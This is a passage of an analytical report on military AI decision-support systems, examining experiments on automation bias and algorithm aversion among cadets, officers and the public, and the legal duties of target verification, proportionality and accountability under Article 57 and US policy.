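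Experiments support this up to a point. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) conclude in *What is Human in Judgment?* that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. They cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reported that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. But this compares steady accuracy with varying accuracy, so steadiness may matter as much as the level of accuracy. An aid that is occasionally less accurate may keep its users alert.

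A more accurate model can let fewer errors through even if the analyst checks it less carefully. Suppose a model labels 1,000 objects. If it is 80 percent accurate and a wary analyst catches nine in ten of its 200 errors, 20 get through. If it is 99 percent accurate and a relaxed analyst catches only three of its ten errors, seven get through. This advantage can disappear if conditions change. If snow cuts the better model's accuracy to 80 percent and the relaxed analyst still catches only three errors in ten, 140 get through.

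The form of the output also matters. In a 2010 review of this research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that automation bias tends to be stronger when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports the analysis. It is also stronger when the aid gives no confidence estimate for each case. This evidence suggests that soldiers and officers are less likely to challenge a recommendation to strike a particular target first than a label on an image.

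Some failures to check are the fault of whoever designed the job rather than the person doing it. If a headquarters sends an analyst more nominations than she can examine, she will approve wrong ones however sceptical she is. Jovchevski and colleagues don't count errors made under an unreasonable workload as automation bias. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about standing procedures that call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants.

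### Why people reject a machine that is usually right

People often judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. In experiments published in 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to choose between an algorithm's estimates and those of a less accurate human, either themselves or another participant. People who had watched the algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, while they tolerated similar mistakes by the human. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that participants who had not seen the algorithm err chose it more often than they chose the human. The experiments therefore don't show that people dislike algorithms in general, although they are often cited as proof of this.

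Other reasons can add to this. Some people want to keep control of the decision, or think it wrong for a machine to make certain judgements. Some believe that an experienced person knows things no algorithm could take into account, which is sometimes true, as with the patrol leader who notices that the shops are shut. Others don't understand how a simple formula could do so well.

People who reject good advice may also escape some of the blame. Psychologists have found that people condemn harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. An officer who ignores a correct warning may therefore be blamed less than one who orders a strike on a false nomination, and may be able to say that the warning was one of many. Kahn and colleagues think this is partly why militaries worry more about automation bias than about algorithm aversion.

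People have died both because military crews trusted automated systems too much and because they trusted them too little. In the 2003 Iraq war, US Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Jovchevski and colleagues report that the operators followed the system's classification even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong. Kahn and colleagues report that in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner and shot it down.

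### How does knowledge of AI change reliance on it?

The largest experiment with a military task used civilians. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Respondents decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary. They could tell from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail.

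Everyone began with five practice rounds, which had no time limit and gave immediate feedback. In the ten real rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer, and the picture hid some of the features. After answering, they usually received advice from a supposed team member. The researchers described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or "still undergoing testing". They also decided at random whether the advice was right. Respondents could then keep or change their answer. In rounds without advice, they could not change it.

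Respondents changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. For AI advice, the rate varied with their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it, which Horowitz and Kahn combined into one score. Respondents with the lowest score had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to a peak of 25 percent as scores increased, then fell to 16 percent among those with the highest score. In the raw data, the peak was near the average score.

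Horowitz and Kahn explain the curve with the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know a little about a subject to overestimate how much they know. Someone who has never used AI is wary of it, someone who has read a few articles expects too much, and someone who has worked with it knows where it fails. The chance of switching rose most with familiarity, which mostly meant having heard or read about AI. It went from 19 to 29 percent before falling to 22.

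The explanation is plausible, but the switching rates alone can't establish it because they count both switches that corrected a mistake and switches that introduced one. Horowitz and Kahn treat the 20 percent rate among the least informed as a sign of aversion and the 16 percent rate among the best informed as a sign of appropriate reliance, although the best informed relied on the AI even less. Their stronger evidence comes from respondents who had done badly during practice. Among them, the share of consequential switches that corrected an error rather than causing one rose with AI background, from about half to nearly 70 percent.

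The average respondent identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, only slightly more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who could barely do the task had good reason to want help. Respondents who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect score. The perfect scorers also paid more attention to what they were told about the AI. They switched about 20 percent of the time when told it was well tested and 16 percent when told it was still in testing.

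### Are West Point cadets better calibrated?

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, which trains Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds with AI advice, in which respondents could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

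| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row comes from a regression that adjusts for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. Its figures are about twice those in the second row because it includes only trials in which the AI's advice was wrong. The 3.9 percent appears to be a share of all trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could make this mistake. The advice was wrong about half the time, so the cadets made 20 errors in roughly 258 opportunities, or 7.8 percent, and the public made 143 in about 796, or 18 percent. The regression figures are therefore more useful to a commander who wants to know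 how often people will follow wrong advice.

On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The exact size of the gap is less certain, because the 95 percent confidence interval is 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in AI was better calibrated, but they acknowledge that whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice did not make them any readier than the other group to follow correct advice. Calibrated trust means both rejecting wrong advice and accepting correct advice, so the results seem to support the conclusion only for wrong advice.

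The 44.4 percent figure is doubtful, however. The AI's advice should have been correct in about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials, so 229 rejections would mean that they rejected correct advice almost nine times out of ten. A cadet can reject correct advice only after starting with a wrong answer, and the cadets are very unlikely to have started out wrong that often, since they had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly. Most of these "rejections" were almost certainly cases where a cadet already had the right answer, got the same answer from the AI, and kept it.

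The table in Kahn and colleagues' paper may include trials in which the AI agreed with the respondent, although they write that they filtered for trials in which it disagreed. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, which would produce about 524 trials before any filtering, close to the 516 in the table. If the table does include cases of agreement, any two groups that mostly keep their first answers will have a "rejection" rate a little below 50 percent, so the near-identical rates would be no evidence that cadets and civilians are equally averse to algorithms. A better measure would be how often people corrected a wrong first answer when the AI was right, which Kahn and colleagues don't report.

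The cadets may have resisted wrong advice simply because they were much better at identifying aircraft. The comparable civilians got 52 percent of the practice aircraft right, about as many as they would have by guessing. A cadet who recognises a friendly aircraft by its tail can ignore an algorithm that labels it hostile without knowing anything about AI. The difference in resistance remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, which counts against this explanation, but five practice pictures are a crude measure of skill.

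The same regression does not directly support the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets. Their average AI background score was 0.41, against 0.25 for the public, but the score did not predict who followed wrong advice. That may be because the regression was linear, while the earlier study had found a curved relationship. Or something else about West Point may have made the difference, such as the habit of making decisions under pressure or the sort of person who applies.

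The best sign of calibration is that the cadets trusted the adviser more when it was described as well tested, while whether it was a human or an AI made little difference to them. Good officers should pay attention to testing and ignore the label "AI" in this way. Across all treatments, the cadets switched in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. The young civilians switched at almost the same rate in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 percent.

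In this experiment, however, the "extensively tested" AI was right about half the time, as was the untested one, and respondents had no record of past results that would have shown this. The experiment therefore showed that cadets listen when someone vouches for a system. This is useful if that person is honest and competent, but in a headquarters they may work for the supplier.

The randomised advice also complicates the idea of algorithm aversion, because the aid was right only half the time, less often than a cadet who was right three quarters of the time. The cadets would have scored best by ignoring it. They couldn't have known this, so it's fair to study how they reacted to what they were led to believe. But because the advice was random, the experiment can't show how much a soldier loses by distrusting a good system.

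The two groups also answered at different times, the public in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap doesn't matter because the aircraft task hasn't changed and most people's understanding of AI is still shallow. That is reasonable for the aircraft task but weaker for attitudes to AI, since someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a reference may treat all AI advice differently. Kahn and colleagues themselves attribute some of the cadets' higher AI background to the intervening years. The civilians also came from nine countries, while the cadets all attended West Point. A new survey of American students would have separated the effect of West Point from the effect of the date.

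The cadets were both more enthusiastic and more worried about AI than the public. Kahn and colleagues scored each statement by subtracting the percentage who disagreed from the percentage who agreed. The cadets scored 87.7 and the public 72.5 on whether AI has many beneficial applications. The cadets scored 36.2 and the public 16.2 on whether AI is dangerous, and the cadets scored -6.9 and the public 26.6 on whether it is on balance more accurate than humans.

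Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reported these results as good news about training. The study didn't train its participants, so it can't show that training worked. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who co-wrote the study, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

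### Which features make senior officers trust AI?

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers who were attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. They were more senior than the lieutenants the cadets will become, and the American armed forces choose many of their generals and admirals from such officers. In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, he reports nearly 100 usable responses and describes the group as a convenience sample that doesn't represent the US military.

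Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents rate scenarios whose features vary at random. The officers read about a large war against a strong adversary in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology. One scenario might describe a fully autonomous drone that carries out strikes with moderate precision, saves 20 soldiers and operates under no regulation. Another might describe a ground system that collects intelligence under international rules. Each officer rated nine scenarios on a five-point scale from strong distrust to strong trust, which Lushenko rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

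Because the features vary independently, he could measure each one's effect separately. The effect of precision, for example, is the average rating of all scenarios with maximum precision minus the average rating of those with moderate precision, with everything else varying. A difference of 0.25 is one full step on the original scale.

| Feature | Comparison | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | highest number rather than 0–2 | −0.31 |
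| Precision | maximum rather than moderate | +0.11 |
| Autonomy | full rather than shared with a human | −0.09 |
| Regulation | international rather than none | +0.09 |
| Purpose | collecting intelligence rather than strikes | +0.07 |
| Purpose | protecting forces rather than strikes | +0.05 (weak evidence) |
| Contribution to the mission | high rather than medium | +0.05 |
| Platform | ground, air or space | no clear effect |
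| Other users | adversaries, allies or partners | no clear effect |

The ninth feature was the number of American soldiers the technology saved, and trust was lowest, at 0.58, when it saved the fewest. Civilian deaths affected trust far more than any other feature. The highest number of deaths lowered trust by more than a full step, while maximum precision raised it by less than half a step. Officers rated systems under US regulation almost as highly as those under international regulation (0.66 and 0.67), so they seem to want some oversight but have little preference about whose. They also rated AI that people operate entirely by hand lower than AI that shares control with a human.

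Officers were especially wary of fully autonomous strikes. One wrote of wanting precision "above 95 percent accuracy" from strike systems with no human to hold accountable. Even with that accuracy, how many of the system's nominations were wrong would depend on the base rate of real targets.

Lushenko presents the results as evidence that officers remain sceptical of AI, but the officers are perhaps better described as willing to trust it under some conditions. Most of the averages he reports fall between 0.58 and 0.70, on a scale where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 is one step towards trust. Only one of them, 0.47 for the scenarios with the most civilian deaths, is on the distrustful side.

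It also isn't clear that the survey measured the kind of trust that matters when an officer has to decide whether to rely on a warning. The scenarios included the outcome, such as how many civilians died, which an officer making that decision doesn't yet know. Rating a weapon lower because it killed many civilians is closer to a moral verdict than to an estimate of reliability. Lushenko's title and argument are about AI advice to leaders on strategy, but the scenarios describe battlefield equipment. He argues that officers probably apply similar standards at every level, but the survey didn't test this.

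Stated trust can differ from behaviour too. Logg and colleagues cite research in which people followed their intuition while recognising that another judgement was more likely to be correct. An officer could rate her trust in a system at four out of five in a survey and still overrule it whenever its output differed from her own judgement.

A month after surveying the officers, Lushenko gave a similar survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares students at American universities to become officers. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to accept a less accurate system, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission. These results seem to conflict with the caution of the West Point cadets, but both findings could be right, because Lushenko asked for opinions about imagined weapons, while the West Point study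 recorded what people did with advice about a picture.

### When professionals discount good advice

Logg and colleagues measured behaviour, and their work is the best reason to think that some security professionals trust algorithms too little. In their experiments, people made an estimate, received advice and then gave a final estimate. The researchers calculated how far each person had moved:

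weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Weight on advice is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the gap between the two. If someone guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 183 pounds, is advised 163, and settles on 177, she has moved 6 of the 20 pounds, so her weight on advice is 30 percent. If she ignores the advice, it is zero. When the adviser is one other person picked at random, moving halfway is usually best, because two people's errors partly cancel out. Most people move only 30 to 35 percent of the way, so their estimates are less accurate than they could be.

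In the first experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight in this way. Everyone received the same advice of 163 pounds, which was the average of 415 earlier guesses and one pound below his actual weight. The researchers told some participants that the number came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The first group moved 45 percent of the way towards the advice, and the second group moved 30 percent. Logg and colleagues called this preference algorithm appreciation. They found it again when people predicted the popularity of songs and whether one person would find another attractive. When they asked other researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, those researchers expected aversion to the algorithm.

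Participants' preference for the algorithm weakened when they had to choose between its estimate and their own. People overrate their own judgement compared with almost anyone else's, so someone may reject an algorithm's estimate because they prefer their own, not because they distrust algorithms. This matters for studies of officers, who nearly always have their own opinion to defend.

National security professionals who made forecasts regularly also relied less on the algorithm's advice than lay people did. In the last of the six main experiments, Logg and colleagues had both groups estimate weights and make forecasts, and the professionals' final answers were less accurate because they discounted the advice. The advice of 163 pounds was so close to the true weight that discounting it left errors that following it would have removed. The sample included only 70 professionals, and estimating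 a stranger's weight isn't part of intelligence work, but forecasting is, which makes the result harder to dismiss.

The professionals and the West Point cadets both moved less towards advice than ordinary people did. This hurt the professionals, because the advice they received was excellent, but protected the cadets, whose advice was no better than chance. Whether a general tendency to trust or distrust AI is right therefore depends on how good the system is, and somebody has to know that.

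### Would commanders in combat do the same?

No lives were at stake in any of these experiments. West Point gave its cadets extra credit worth 0.1 percent of the course for taking part, and the survey took about 12 minutes. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which is a hint of how pressure might change behaviour. A tired officer with a blurred image and two minutes to decide may rely on the AI even more. Some of that extra reliance would be justified, since she can't see the aircraft clearly, but it would also make her more vulnerable to the AI's mistakes.

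Seniority doesn't consistently make people trust AI more or less. A 2023 study of mammograms found that wrong AI recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, though the inexperienced were more likely to follow them. In Mosier's later research, experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had not flagged. The security professionals in Logg's experiment relied too little on the algorithm. A colonel may be less likely than a lieutenant to accept a false label but more likely to overlook something the system has missed.

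Lushenko points out that military leaders set norms that influence whether their subordinates adopt a technology. If a general likes a new system, a captain may follow its recommendations whatever he privately thinks of them, and an anonymous survey would not detect this.

The aircraft experiments probably made automation bias look rarer than it would be in use, because respondents always committed to their own answer before they saw the AI's. In a system such as Maven, the AI's yellow box is already on the screen when the analyst starts looking, and nothing requires her to reach her own answer first.

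The largest gap in the evidence concerns errors of omission, in which people fail to notice things that a system doesn't flag. Kahn and colleagues could not measure these errors in the aircraft experiments, because respondents had no chance to act in the rounds without advice. They may be the more common danger in combat intelligence, because people rarely look at what the software has not flagged. To measure them, a unit would have to slip pictures of launchers that the model had missed into an analyst's normal workload and count how many she found.

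## What must a human check before a strike, and who is responsible?

When an analyst accepts a wrong label and civilians die, whether anyone has broken the law depends largely on what people checked beforehand. Most of the required checks come from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so it covers staff officers as well as the commander. The United States and Israel never ratified the protocol. However, *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) concludes that the duty to verify targets is likely also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified the treaty.

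These duties stay the same when software proposes the target, but software can change how well people carry them out. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, studied reports about Israel's operations since October 2023 and argue that decision-support systems increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets. This could limit or even exclude human involvement in decisions with legal consequences, so they reject the common view that these systems are harmless because they only assist people. Their argument holds better for some checks than for others, because software can handle some of the questions much better than others.

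### Is this the right target?

In 1999 NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for a different building. Wolf cites the case to show that the duty to verify a target must cover its identification as well as its legal status. Careful legal work on a factory is wasted if the pilot flies so high that he bombs a similar one nearby.

Software can help a lot with identification, since it can label a truck under trees and follow it from one camera to the next. A person still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough, which includes checking how old the image is and whether two sources that agree are independent.

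Wolf points out that when software proposes people instead of vehicles as targets, staff must establish both that a man belongs to an armed group and that the person they are about to strike is that man. A soldier at a checkpoint makes only the first judgement, because the man is in front of him. Software might conclude from months of phone records that a man belongs to the group, and someone then has to find him. If he has lent his phone to his cousin, staff can be right about his membership and still kill the cousin. According to Wolf, current targeting procedures don't separate these steps because troops in the field usually need only one of them.

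### Is it a lawful military objective?

An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A rocket launcher nearly always qualifies, while a bridge may qualify on the day an armoured column needs it but not a month later. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual in 2023 so that US commanders, too, must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

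Wolf sees little sign that states want AI to decide which kinds of people or objects they may lawfully attack. People make that decision, for example about the active members of a particular armed group, and software then looks for individuals who fit. It might detect the thing that makes someone a target, such as carrying ammunition for the group, or it might use proxies, which are features that tend to go with membership but don't make anyone a target. A uniform is usually a good proxy, but frequently changing phones is a weak one because many civilians do it.

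Weak proxies become more useful in combination, which Wolf illustrates with invented numbers. Someone with all ten suspicious features might have a 90 percent chance of being a fighter, and someone with nine might have a 75 or 80 percent chance, depending on which one is missing. Somebody then has to decide what score is enough. Suppose that people with every feature are fighters 99 percent of the time, but only half of the fighters have every feature. A system that required every feature would miss the other half. Lowering the required score would catch more of them but also flag more civilians.

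Deciding where to set that score means weighing civilian lives against military gains, so it isn't a technical question. Whoever sets it makes one of the most important legal decisions in the process, perhaps months before any strike and with no particular target in mind.

Error rates are also easy to misread. Wolf uses "rate of false positives" in one place for the share of civilians whom the system wrongly flags, and in another for the share of flagged people who are civilians. As with attack warnings, these numbers can be very different when the system is looking for something rare. In a city with 980,000 civilians and 20,000 fighters, a system that flags 80 percent of the fighters and 1 percent of the civilians would flag 16,000 fighters and 9,800 civilians. Its rate of false positives would be 1 percent in the first sense and 38 percent in the second.

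Wolf describes two ways for a reviewer to catch wrong nominations. The reviewer can judge from the system's own data whether the result seems right, or bring in evidence the system didn't use. New evidence is probably more useful. If the system flagged a man because of his phone contacts, rereading them will tend to lead the reviewer to the same conclusion, while a report that he drives an ambulance could overturn it.

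### How much civilian harm, and is it too much?

Software can estimate civilian harm by counting the buildings within a weapon's blast radius and working out how many people are likely to be inside them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, imagine how a staff might use this. An analyst asks for ways to strike a target, and the system pairs aircraft with munitions to reduce the risk to civilians and friendly forces. New intelligence then shows that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already in the area. The available munition has a larger blast radius, and the system raises its estimate of the harm. The commander and a military lawyer must then weigh the target's possible escape against the greater danger to people nearby.

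This helps, because a staff working by hand might not finish a new estimate before the target left. But an estimate covers only what its designers put into it. A person has to check for what it may have left out, such as rockets on the truck that would explode after the first hit, or a clinic that would lose power if the blast brought down a cable. They also have to check whether the population data is current, since three families may have moved into the basement since last month's count.

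The law also requires planners to choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm, or at least keep it as low as feasible, and to warn civilians if circumstances permit. A commander who could wait an hour for a market to close without losing any military advantage should wait, even if the deaths expected from striking immediately would not have been excessive. If some civilian harm is still expected after these precautions, the proportionality rule forbids the attack if that harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.

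No formula can decide whether a strike is proportionate, because deaths and military advantage have no common unit. A model might predict that hitting a rocket launcher will kill between zero and four people in a nearby house. To judge the military advantage of destroying the launcher, someone has to know whether it has any rockets left, what it threatens and what the commander plans to do the next day. Taylor Woodcock concluded that these systems currently can't make the contextual and value-based judgements that proportionality requires, according to a summary of her work by the Asser Institute (2023), a legal research centre in The Hague.

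Officers may also be bad at judging proportionality, and are probably as inconsistent about it as clinicians are about diagnoses. Consistency gave formulas their advantage over clinicians, but those formulas were fitted to known outcomes. A force can compare its casualty estimates with the deaths it later finds, so a well-tested model could well predict casualties better than an officer. But no later observation shows whether the deaths were "excessive", so a formula for proportionality has no outcomes to be fitted to.

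Numbers can still influence the judgement in ways nobody intended. In 2011 the US military introduced a cut-off value for civilian casualties, the number of expected deaths above which a strike needed higher-level approval. The cut-off didn't define what was lawful, but an officer with a limit of ten may start to think of nine expected deaths as acceptable. The Pentagon had dropped it from its doctrine by 2018. Software that turned a target nomination green whenever the estimate fell below a set number would bring the same problem back.

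### Legal advice, approval and the duty to cancel

Under Additional Protocol I, armed forces must have legal advisers available to commanders when necessary, but the commander makes the decision. Software can find the relevant rule of engagement, check the no-strike list and record which steps the staff have completed. It is poorly suited to judging whether a strike is lawful, because that depends on the contested judgements above. The adviser needs to know which features produced a nomination and how often the system has been wrong, because she can't give useful advice based on a score alone.

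Software can show a commander the image, the harm estimate and the lawyer's opinion on one screen. Article 57 doesn't set a minimum time for reviewing them. It requires the commander to do everything "feasible", which the treaty's drafters generally understood as what is practically possible given both humanitarian and military considerations. Wolf reads this as requiring a precaution if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military burden, such as delay or extra staff.

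On this reading, the duty depends on how often the system is wrong. If a slower method halved the number of wrong nominations, it would remove 100 errors per 1,000 nominations at an initial error rate of 20 percent, but only 5 at 1 percent. A force that hasn't measured its error rate therefore can't know how much checking the law requires, so Wolf lists measuring it as the first precaution.

Treating delay as a military disadvantage is open to abuse, because a force could argue that speed is its whole advantage and that checking is therefore never feasible. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch argues that a force can't create its own time pressure and then use it as an excuse. This seems right, at least for clear cases. A headquarters that sets itself a quota of 200 targets a day has chosen to be short of time, whereas a unit with three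 minutes to check before an enemy launcher may fire has not. The cases in between are harder, such as when a force works fast because a slower pace would give the enemy more time to move or hide.

The duties continue after the commander approves the strike. Those carrying it out, including pilots and drone operators, must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Software could be very useful for this, since it can monitor the target while the crew prepares the weapon and warn them if a bus stops nearby. But developers must design it to look for reasons to stop, because a model trained only to find launchers may not flag children who walk into view. The warning must also reach someone who can stop the strike in time. An analyst who has to telephone two headquarters may be too late.

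### Which rules cover decision support?

Directive 3000.09, the best-known American policy on autonomy in war, probably doesn't cover most of this software, because it governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every strike. Michael Horowitz, who co-authored the aircraft experiments and led a Pentagon policy office at the time, called the revision "not a major policy change" and said that the directive prohibits no particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). People who authorise or operate these weapons must still do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war and the rules of engagement, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone,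 2023).

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. This is broadly right, but the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that point out potential targets to an operator, so a detection tool built into a weapon could be covered. Maven is much harder to fit under that definition because it is a separate platform that serves many weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing this kind of gap by treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system.

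The law still applies to decision support, because the duties in Article 57 depend on what people do, whatever tools they use. But there are no specific requirements for designing, testing and reviewing this software before officers rely on it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* similarly reports that the rules of engagement constrain the military's use of AI, but that the directive has no specific testing protocols for it.

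The directive may change soon or may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. Anyone applying the 2023 text should first check whether it has been replaced. The memorandum's stated aim is to "responsibly accelerate" the use of AI in intelligence and warfighting, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS he feared the department would move too fast to think through the consequences.

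An earlier Pentagon memorandum of 9 January 2026, *Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance*, also pushed for speed. Human Rights Watch cites it as an example of how states have come to treat military AI as an imperative. The memorandum ordered officials to write "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts, which leaves suppliers less room to restrict how the military uses their models. Congress has been more concerned with testing. Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 provides for a Pentagon team that will develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing before that framework is ready. Even a good assessment of a model wouldn't show whether the officer using it has time to check its output.

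International commitments are weaker. The Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in 2023 and other states have joined, isn't legally binding. Under its training clause, states should train the people who use military AI or approve its use to understand what a system can and can't do, make judgements that fit the context, and reduce the risk of automation bias. Human Rights Watch complains that the abstract language of "responsibility" in declarations of this kind risks obscuring duties that states already have. The training clause is more concrete, but it leaves each state to decide what training is enough.

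The main United Nations talks have for years concerned autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI more generally in December 2024, and the Secretary-General reported on the subject in June 2025. Another resolution, 80/58, passed in December 2025 and led to informal, non-binding exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. Human Rights Watch used them to call for an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on any AI system until states have put safeguards in place.

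States haven't agreed where to discuss AI decision-support systems. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) describe three options in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. States could add these systems to the talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or give them no special treatment. Blanchard and Bruun think the similarities and differences between the two technologies could justify any of these, so the choice will be political. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can attack it at once, while a decision-support system causes harm only if a person acts on its mistake. How much this human step protects civilians depends on what the person does.

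### When does approval count as a decision?

Defenders of these systems usually point to the officer who approves the strike. Israel, for example, has responded to media reports by arguing that critics should look at the whole targeting process, and that its forces verify targets as they would without AI.

This view has merit, because commanders have always relied on work they couldn't repeat themselves. A general who approves a strike hasn't listened to the intercepts or recruited the informant. If she knows what a source is good for, can question it and is free to say no, a target nominated by software need not be very different from one nominated by a junior analyst. Supporters add that faster data processing could reduce human error and civilian harm, but Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* says this claim is hard to reconcile with reports from Gaza. On this view, oversight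 is adequate if a trained officer with the authority to refuse makes the decision, and if the staff have confirmed the target through their normal procedures and taken legal advice.

When a general asks a junior analyst how he knows something, the analyst can answer, and may admit that he was guessing. With software, the reviewer often can't find out how it reached its result, and Human Rights Watch lists several reasons. It may be impossible to trace the model's reasoning, or to work out how the system's sensors, classifiers and displays affected each other. The reviewer may not know what data went in. Secrecy rules or a company's trade secrets may hide the details, or nobody may have written them down. Only the untraceable reasoning is specific to machine learning. A headquarters could fix much of the rest by keeping better records and letting reviewers read them.

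Critics regard approval as nominal if the reviewer lacks time, evidence or freedom to refuse. Blanchard and Bruun warn that people may passively approve whatever the system recommends, and journalists have reported that reviews in Gaza took about 20 seconds per person. Freedom to refuse matters as much as time, but gets less attention. An officer will reject too few recommendations if she has to explain every rejection in writing but can approve with one click, or if her superiors judge her by the number of targets struck.

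The critics set demanding standards. Human Rights Watch wants systems to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and to run at a speed and scale their users can mentally handle. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one accountable person for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets or recommendations to use lethal force. They also want careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage, legal review of the software as a "means or method of warfare", and logs that record the system's reasoning in readable form.

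Some of these demands suit certain tasks better than others. An analyst has little need for a model to explain why it labelled an object a launcher, because she can check the picture. But when software classifies a man as a fighter from a hundred weak signals, she has almost nothing to review without an explanation. Careful review at every stage would also use up much of the staff time that the software saves. That seems justified for nominating people as targets, but excessive for thousands of truck labels that nobody plans to act on. Rosen and Anderson-Samways ask for records of a model's reasoning that are faithful as well as readable, because a record helps only if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

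The two sides also disagree about learning on the job. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, in a paper that favours faster adoption, recommend that command centres use these systems during real operations so that users gain experience and engineers get feedback. Human Rights Watch objects that a force must establish how a system behaves before using it against real people. A headquarters could partly satisfy both by running the new system beside its existing process, comparing the results, and not acting on the system's nominations until it knows how often they are wrong.

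Measurement could settle much of this argument. Wolf uses the term "detection rate" for the share of a system's false nominations that human reviewers catch. A force could measure it in the same way as missed launchers, by planting nominations that it knows to be false, with safeguards to stop anyone acting on them. If reviewers catch nearly all of them, their approval is a real decision even when it is quick, but if they catch only one in ten, their review offers little protection, whatever their training and rank.

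### Who answers for a wrong strike?

Suppose the truck under the trees was a water tanker, and the strike killed the driver and four people filling cans. This may be a terrible mistake, but if everyone took all feasible precautions, possibly nobody broke the law, because legal responsibility depends on the information reasonably available to people at the time. That was also true before AI, but software makes it harder to find out whether people took those precautions.

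The analyst is at fault for confirming a wrong label if she had a clear picture and the time to look at it, and her superiors could discipline her for negligence. If she had hundreds of labels to confirm in an hour, most of the fault lies with whoever organised her work. A war crime requires more than an honest mistake. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for unlawful attacks on civilians, while the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge.

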